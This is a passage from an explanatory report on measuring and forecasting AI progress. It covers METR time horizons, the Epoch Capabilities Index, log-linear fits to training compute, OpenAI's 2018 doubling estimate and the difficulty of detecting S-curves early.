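On the original suite, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. The new tasks cut that to 2.3 times. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a week after METR published the new suite, and the upper end for that model was more than five times the central estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that the benchmark was "nearly saturated" and that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview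 to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

With so few long tasks, analysis choices that should barely matter can change the result. METR had fitted its curves using regularization, which penalized steep curves and made every fit slightly too shallow. For a model that passes most tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so its estimated horizon is longer. When METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

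In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR also left out the tasks it has made public, about 15% of the suite. This cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%.

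Errors in the human completion times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest listed times are likely to be partly overestimates, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

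Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is twice too long, every horizon doubles, which moves the line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, and the slope determines the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, however. This could happen if METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test that possibility without more data.

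### The November 2026 suite

METR has since built a suite with longer tasks. The first results appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months, which means growth of roughly 10× per year.

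A 40-hour work week is longer than any task in the January suite, so METR has raised the maximum length of tasks that a program can score. It has also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. A long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence of how well a model would choose a research direction.

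### Equal factors and unequal steps

On METR's chart, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to examine whether the two steps require the same improvement in a model.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that could take whatever shape best fit the results, as long as it never sloped downward. In a fuller version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, allowing for similarities between tasks in the same family.

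Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and it rose in close to a straight line outside that range. A model that can do half of the 3-minute tasks therefore needs only slightly more ability to do half of the 30-minute ones, and that small gain doubles its horizon more than three times. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold rise, but it takes a much larger improvement.

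To test their curves, the two statisticians split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted results in the fifth, rotating through all five. Both versions beat a METR-style straight line on all 12 accuracy measures they calculated. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide.

The finding therefore has little effect on the latest horizons but a larger effect on the growth rate. METR's trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about four minutes, which is inside the flat stretch, so some of the trend's early doublings required less improvement than the later ones.

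Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version also gives each model an ability score based on its results on every task. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² is 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of overall ability on its tasks even where the minutes on the axis are wrong.

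Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line as tasks get longer. If week-long tasks are barely harder for models than day-long ones, models will cross that range quickly, but if week-long tasks are much harder, progress will seem to stall. In some other fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. When METR tried the method on video understanding, the time people took had little connection with whether a model succeeded.

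### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's index does without human time. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The made-up scores in the table near the start of this section follow this formula, with α equal to 1 and C reaching D in year 3.

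Benchmarks of very different difficulty can be compared using models that have been tested on several of them. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability two units higher than A's. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability and three units above A's. Model A has never been tested on the hard benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would score 5%.

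Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α for 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's current index uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, which gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between index values are meaningful, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or to calculate a yearly growth factor for the index.

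The index has no maximum because no single benchmark limits it, but it still needs a supply of new benchmarks that the best models haven't saturated. Until some models do well on a benchmark, there is little evidence of how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

A single number also hides specialization. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If developers train specifically for well-known benchmarks, the index will overstate their models' general capability.

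### Linear and exponential views of the same progress

The linear rise of the top index score, at 14 points a year, is compatible with the exponential growth of time horizons. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where h is the 50% horizon in minutes and C is on their original scale. The match was fairly close, with an R² of 0.85. Whenever C rises by a fixed amount, h multiplies by a fixed factor, so a straight line on one chart becomes an exponential on the other. Their data showed C rising by 0.55 a year, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year.

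When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that 5 points on the current scale correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's figure for models since 2023 is 130.8 days. Such a close match is partly luck, because the rule is approximate and the two trends cover different periods.

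The rule can also be checked model by model. The index scores in the table are from Epoch AI, and the horizons are from METR. The last column is calculated from GPT-5, assuming one doubling for every 5 points.

| Model | Index score | Measured 50% horizon | Horizon predicted from the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 minutes | 69 minutes |
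| o3 | 147.1 | 121 minutes | 142 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes | (starting point) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 719 minutes | 427 minutes |

The index rises by less than a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the measured horizon grows about 200-fold. Yet a single rule converts one into the other to within a factor of about 2.3. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends mostly on which of the two measures is used.

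The ranking of models is less exact. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same index score, but METR measured horizons of 320 and 214 minutes. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be noise. It could also be because Claude models are strong at programming, which counts for more in METR's suite than in Epoch AI's mix of benchmarks.

### Whether capability has a natural unit

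Gregory Lewis, a critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that no available scale is right for measuring AI capability. A claim that AI progress is steady or accelerating needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, just as going from one meter to two adds the same length as going from two to three. Lewis accepts that test results can usually show which of two models is better, but denies that they show by how much.

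Treating capability as proportional to time horizon leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 one of about 12, so the 7-hour gain would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long tasks take people, not from how AI improves. Each equal step in difficulty tends to multiply the time a person needs, so a model that improved at a constant rate would show an exponentially growing horizon.

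Taking logarithms avoids this absurdity but doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal gain. The index has a similar weakness because its spacing depends on assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. A curve of another shape might fit the scores about as well and put different distances between the models. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of progress. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative, since money already measures something people care about.

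Epoch AI defends its scale by arguing that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on it, and that a change in slope means faster or slower progress. This defense assumes the equal spacing that Lewis disputes, so it doesn't answer his objection. Epoch AI does grant that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

A better reply uses the ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian calculated. In their fuller version, a one-unit rise in ability multiplies a model's odds of passing by about the same factor on every task, easy or hard. The scale therefore has a real unit, and anyone can test whether the scores predict results on tasks left out of the fit. Lewis would answer, correctly, that the scores measure success on a set of test tasks, which isn't the same as capability. Statements such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" have no clear meaning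 on any of these scales.

However, a forecast doesn't need a natural unit of capability if it predicts something measurable. For example, it can predict when a model will first complete half of a given set of 40-hour tasks. The actual date doesn't depend on whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or index points.

The choice of axis still matters for extrapolation, because forecasters usually extend a straight line. If horizons went from 4 hours to 8 in six months, a straight line in hours gives 12 hours after another six months, while a straight line on a log plot gives 16. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons much better than a straight line in hours did. That is a good reason to extrapolate horizons on a log plot, even if nobody can say how much more capable a model becomes with each doubling.

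## Fitting a growth rate to the data

Forecasters usually estimate a growth rate with log-linear regression, which takes logarithms of the data and finds the straight line closest to them. They then extend that line to make a forecast. Most disagreements about growth rates come from the choice of data.

### A fit by hand

The table lists the training compute of five large language models. GPT-3's figures come from Epoch AI, and the others come from *Compute-intensive models*, a table in Epoch AI's database. The variable t is the number of years since GPT-3's release, and y is the base-10 logarithm of training compute.

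| Model | Release | t | Training compute (operations) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Late May 2020 | 0 | 3 × 10²³ | 23.48 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.80 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 3.53 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 4.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.58 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.73 | 4.64 × 10²⁶ | 26.67 |

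Regression picks the line y = a + b·t that makes the squared vertical distances from the points to the line add up to as little as possible. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages, here 3.04 and 25.35. GPT-3 came out 3.04 years before the average date and lies 1.87 below the average y. It therefore adds 3.04 × 1.87 = 5.69 to the upper sum and 3.04² = 9.25 to the lower one. With all five models, the sums are 8.35 and 13.63, so b is 0.613 orders of magnitude per year. The growth factor is 10^0.613, or 4.1× per year, and the doubling time is 0.301 / 0.613 = 0.49 years, or 5.9 months.

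The line is fitted to the logarithm of compute, so a model with twice the compute the line predicts counts as much as a model with half. Grok-3 would dominate a fit to raw compute, because it used nine times as much as any other model in the table.

### How far one point moves the line

Small changes to the list give quite different growth rates:

| Models in the fit | Growth factor | Doubling time |
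|---|---|---|
| All five | 4.1× per year | 5.9 months |
| All five plus PaLM 2 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Without Llama 3.1-405B | 4.6× | 5.4 months |
| Without Grok-3 | 3.6× | 6.5 months |
| From March 2023 | 4.0× | 6.0 months |
| From March 2023, without Grok-3 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| From December 2023 | 6.2× | 4.5 months |

Fitting a growth rate to three of five models can give 1.6× or 6.2× per year, depending on which three are chosen. Over three years, the higher rate leads to about 60 times as much compute as the lower one.

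The further a point's date is from the average date, the more the point can change the slope. Google's PaLM 2, from May 2023, used only about a third of the compute that the line gives for its date, but adding it barely changes the slope because its date is near the average. Grok-3 is at the end of the date range, so it affects the slope much more.

The same is true of errors in the estimates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a figure "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. GPT-4's compute figure is speculative, but even a 30-fold error would only move the growth factor to between 3.9× and 4.4×. Grok-3's is confident, but a threefold error would move the growth factor to between 3.6× and 4.7×.

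Starting in March 2023 instead of 2020 hardly changes the central estimate but makes it far less certain. With all five models, the standard 90% confidence interval for the growth factor runs from 2.6× to 6.5×. Without GPT-3, it runs from 0.65× to 24×, so the four later models alone are consistent with shrinking compute. A short window better describes recent growth, however, and METR's choice of start date for time horizons involves the same trade-off.

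### The slope and the next model

A confidence interval for the slope doesn't show how much compute the next model will use, because individual models scatter around the line and more data doesn't remove that scatter.

In the five-model fit, the typical distance from the line, s, is 0.32 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2. For a later date t*, the standard error of the line's height is

s · √(1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

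where n is the number of models. For a single new model, there is an extra 1 under the square root:

s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

One year after Grok-3, the fitted line reaches 10²⁷ operations. The 90% interval for the line extends a factor of 4.3 each way, while the interval for one new model extends a factor of 9.5, from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁸. With data on thousands of similar models, the interval for the line would shrink to almost nothing, but the interval for a new model would still extend a factor of about 3.3 each way.

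Real releases vary this much even within one company. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B and Llama 3.1-70B on the same day, and the larger model used almost five times as much compute. A line fitted to many models also describes a typical one, so it will usually underestimate the largest model of a given year.

Both formulas also assume that growth continues at one constant rate, without a trend break, and that models scatter independently around the line.

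### Which models to count

Larger samples make the fit less sensitive to any single model, but researchers still have to choose which models to include. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, compute grew faster among the top ten models than among all notable ones. The exact cutoff made little difference, with growth between 5.15× and 5.44× per year for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20. But Epoch AI had previously defined the frontier by how far a model's compute stood above the average of its time, and it notes that this definition would have given 3.7× on the same data.

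A narrow sample can also be misleading. Fitting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives a growth rate of 10.9× per year, with a 90% interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. Epoch AI calculates such intervals with a bootstrap. 1,000 times over, it draws a new sample of the same size from the list, allowing repeats, and fits a line to it. The middle 90% of the slopes form the interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on which of the listed models are sampled, but it can't account for models missing from the list.

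Some analysts fit the trend only to record-setters, the models that used more compute than any before them. Suppose the record rises from 10²⁴ operations in 2020 to 10²⁵ in 2022, and no model beats it by 2026. A line through the record-setters gives growth of 3.2× per year whether it is fitted in 2022 or in 2026, because the four years without a record add no points.

A running maximum, which repeats the current record until a new model beats it, at least shows the flat stretch. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts one based on Epoch AI's database. But a running maximum can never fall, so if every developer switched to smaller models, the chart would look the same as if they had all kept training at the record size. Neither kind of series shows training runs that developers abandoned or never released. Records also tend to be overestimates, because among models of similar size, the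 one with the most inflated estimate is the most likely to count as the record.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) advises against fitting trends to record-setters, because outliers are likely to dominate them. For seven record-setters from 2016 to 2022, the paper's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

The outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's programs for playing the board game Go. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model when they appeared in 2017, and the next model of similar scale, Google's Meena, came in 2020. Including them in the top ten lowers the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2× per year to 3.3×, because they raise the starting point. Epoch AI leaves them out because most of their compute went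 into simulating games to produce training data, which makes them unlike other models. That is a reasonable argument, and a better one than their distance from the line, since dropping points that don't fit will always produce a line that fits well.

For some models with undisclosed compute, Epoch AI estimates it from their benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a reference. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates also can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because they assume that it does. As algorithms improve, the method will overestimate the compute of newer models, so Epoch AI didn't apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also made no numerical estimate for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering.

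Leaving out all these models can also bias the trend. If the developers of the largest models are the most secretive, growth will seem to slow when developers are only disclosing less. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, only slightly more than Grok 3. It is impossible to tell from the public figures whether other developers had already done larger runs.

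### Why a high R² proves little

A high R², such as the five-model fit's 0.94, is weak evidence that growth is exponential, although analysts often report it for that purpose. R² is the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. It measures how much better the sloping line fits than a horizontal one, and almost any quantity that rises by several orders of magnitude will have a high R².

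Suppose a quantity grows 8× in the first year, then 6×, 5×, 4×, 3× and finally 2×. Its growth is slowing, yet a straight line fitted to the seven yearly values on a log plot has an R² of 0.98 and a slope of 4.3× per year. If the quantity doubles again in the seventh year, the line will overestimate it by a factor of more than four. The points lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, which shows that a constant growth rate is a poor fit. Comparing how well different curves predict data left out of the fit is a better test than R².

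Real data can also fit an exponential closely just before growth slows. Sevilla and colleagues identified seven unusually large systems from September 2015 to December 2017, across which compute doubled every 3.0 months, or grew 16× per year, with an R² of 0.95. Across the 15 large systems from then until early 2022, compute doubled every 8.7 months, or grew 2.6× per year.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

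The best-known estimate of growth in training compute came from that earlier period. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× per year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, showed systems that were "relatively well known", had used a lot of compute for their time and had developers who published enough detail to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 of them. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations in each model directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier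 that popularized deep learning, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly matter over a 300,000-fold range.

The choice of systems mattered more. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 320,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 18.3 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, so the first and last systems alone give almost the same rate as the whole chart. OpenAI listed several important results that used little compute, but left them out of the fit. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. Its training used about 1/21,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Leaving it out was consistent with a study of the largest runs.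 However, the chart included DQN, an early game-playing system that used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet, and a low point near the start makes a fitted line steeper.

OpenAI wrote that no one can tell from past trends how long growth will last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that this trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

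Within two months, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that, if the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. That cost would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

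The trend had already ended. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. A model on OpenAI's trend line in 2021 would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the trend line into the future. If the trend continued, training the largest model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or eleven months later if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years. They expected the trend to break within two or three years. They suspected that a slowdown had already begun, since GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days rather than the 20,000 that the trend predicted.

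Elsewhere, the report says that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but its own figures imply slower growth. It gives a 600,000-fold increase from AlexNet to GPT-3, which over seven years and eight months is a doubling every 4.8 months.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend couldn't last. Extending their line to GPT-4's release gives about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 75 times Epoch AI's estimate for that model. Training compute grew more slowly than the trend, but still quickly. Grok-3 used about 1,500 times as much as GPT-3 had less than five years earlier, which is growth of about 4.7× per year.

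### Slowdown or sampling

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, compared with OpenAI's 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. To find out why, they fitted their data separately for the period that OpenAI had studied and for the years after it:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 months |
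| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 months |
| Whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 months |

Sevilla and colleagues used twice as many systems and found that growth in OpenAI's period was almost as fast as OpenAI had estimated. The larger sample mainly showed how uncertain the rate was. When they excluded the seven unusually large systems, including the AlphaGo programs, the doubling time rose to 4.5 months, so a few large projects near the end of the period had made the trend steeper.

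The doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part. The fitted line for the first part ends at about 10²¹ operations, while the line for the second part starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, roughly 20 times lower, so a single line through both has to be flatter than either. Typical systems can't have suddenly shrunk 20-fold, so the drop is probably due to which systems are in the data. The change in doubling time from 3.4 to 5.7 months therefore exaggerates how much growth slowed for the average system. Across all systems, the difference between 3.7 and 4.5 months is well within the margin of error.

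The slowdown among the largest systems was real. It appears in both Lyzhov's count of doublings and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which used far more data and left out the two AlphaGo outliers. For the top ten systems, a line whose slope changes once fit better than a single straight line in every bootstrap sample, with growth of 4.2× per year after the change. The date of the change is much less certain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

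Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Past about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Sevilla and colleagues add tight budgets and the 2020 to 2022 chip shortage as possible causes of the slowdown. They also note that companies may have trained large models without publishing them, in which case missing data accounts for part of the slowdown.

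Epoch AI's larger dataset can be used to estimate how much of the drop from OpenAI's 11.5× per year to the later 4.2× was a real slowdown. In that dataset, the growth rate for top-ten models released before June 2020 is 6.9× per year, about halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that about half of the apparent slowdown was real and the other half came from OpenAI's small and unusual sample. The estimate is rough because the 6.9× covers a slightly different period and includes some models released after growth had slowed.

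## Telling steady exponential growth from an S-curve

Log-linear regression assumes that a quantity will keep growing at a constant percentage rate, which no quantity can do forever. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) is technically true. But the slogan doesn't specify when growth will slow, and the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about that.

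### How an S-curve departs from an exponential

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when x is half of K. Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 barely changes the result. What remains is an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / r:

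E(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀))

A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the earliest data on a log plot would get this curve. Dividing the logistic curve by it gives

x / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − x/K

The last step works because x/K equals e^(r(t − t₀)) / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))), which adds to 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) to make 1. The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its matching exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the curve is 10% below the exponential. Its growth rate falls by the same percentage, from r to r(1 − x/K).

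The time left before the inflection point depends on the ratio x/(K − x), which equals e^(r(t − t₀)). This ratio doubles once in every early doubling time and reaches 1 at the inflection point. When x is a tenth of the ceiling K, the ratio is 1/9, so the inflection point is log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doubling times away.

| Share of the ceiling reached (also the gap below the exponential) | Current doubling time, compared with the early one | Early doubling times left until half the ceiling |
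|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 6.6 |
| 5% | 1.05× | 4.2 |
| 10% | 1.11× | 3.2 |
| 20% | 1.25× | 2.0 |
| 33% | 1.5× | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2× | 0 |

Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so 3.2 doubling times are less than a year and a half. A gap of 10% is too small to give usable warning in data this noisy. In the five-model fit of training compute, individual models typically lay a factor of about 2 above or below the line, and a logistic curve falls that far below its exponential only at the inflection point. In practice the gap is even harder to see, because fitting a regression line to the slowing points tilts it toward them.

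### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double about once a year. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100. After three years, they reach 8.0, 7.9 and 7.5. After ten years, they reach 1,024, 506 and 91. With a measurement error of 10%, a forecaster can't tell the three apart in year three, even though their values in year ten differ by up to a factor of 11.

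*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) estimates how much data a logistic fit needs, based on about 35,000 S-curves that Modis and Alain Debecker fitted to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the uncertainty in the ceiling will be below 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%. By the time the data cover half the range, growth has already reached its inflection point. Data on AI are also much less accurate than the rule requires, since even Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be off by a factor of 3.

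Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), written after 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits over 22 years, Modis warns that any fitting program will flatten the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, especially when the data are noisy. Modis compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, one forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though this was within the error Modis had expected.

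Epidemics show the same problem in real data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's active COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020, two weeks into a strict lockdown. Growth was already slowing, but the fit gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would make cases peak. At one end of the 95% forecast range the curve flattened, while at the other it kept growing exponentially at a lower rate. Cases peaked around April 18. Spain had tightened the lockdown on March 30, so the 26% may have been a fair estimate for the earlier rules.

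In this model, a lockdown bends the curve whether or not it is strict enough to end the epidemic. With the median parameter values that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about a month, and cases keep growing exponentially until too few people are left to infect. To find out whether better data would help, the team simulated an epidemic with these values, free of noise and gaps, and fitted the model to its growing phase. The range of possible futures was still wide, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow it.

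Even a past turning point takes time to recognize. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. One came on May 24. With data up to May 25, the estimated final number of cases was 223, with a range of 200 to 247. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271. By June 2 it had fallen to about 249, just outside the first range, and it hardly changed after that.

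Knowledge from outside the data can help estimate where an S-curve will turn and level off. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimated final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the researchers assumed a turning point close to the real one, their estimates of the final size came close to the estimate from the complete data.

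### Mathematics preprints, where the ceiling is known

A percentage of papers can't exceed 100%, so nobody needs to estimate its limit. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, tracked papers that mathematicians had posted online before journal review. The share that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. If this growth were exponential, the share would double about every six weeks and pass the 100% limit in November.

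A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% avoids this, and the calculation is easy with odds. In April, there was 1 paper that acknowledged AI for every 24 that didn't. In August, there was 1 for every 3, so the odds had multiplied by 8 in four months. Another factor of 8 gives odds of 8 to 3 in December, or 73%.

The share could level off far below 100%, because some mathematicians may never use AI or never mention it. The table adds a logistic curve with a ceiling of 50%.

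| Month in 2026 | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| August | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| September | 40% | 36% | 32% |
| October | 63% | 49% | 39% |
| December | 156% | 73% | 46% |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists no newer count for mathematics up to early December. The nearest later figure comes from *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), for which a mathematician at Ghent University read the AI statements in all 152 new papers in two fields of mathematics from September 14 to 18. In 61 of them, or 40%, the authors reported using AI, and in 53 of those they had used it for the mathematics itself. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 40% from 36%. The two fields also may not be typical.

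The next few months of data should show which curve fits better, but the way mathematicians report AI use may change in the meantime. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require a statement on AI with every new submission by the end of the year. De Bie also requested a statement for each of the 152 papers, and several authors promised to add one. Acknowledgments of AI could therefore rise sharply even if mathematicians used it no more than before.

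### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no obvious upper limit, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that its growth may be leveling off. The paper fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models from METR's original data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper was published. Its mean squared error was 27, versus 340 for METR's exponential. The paper calls this comparison unfair because METR fitted its curve to minimize a different error.

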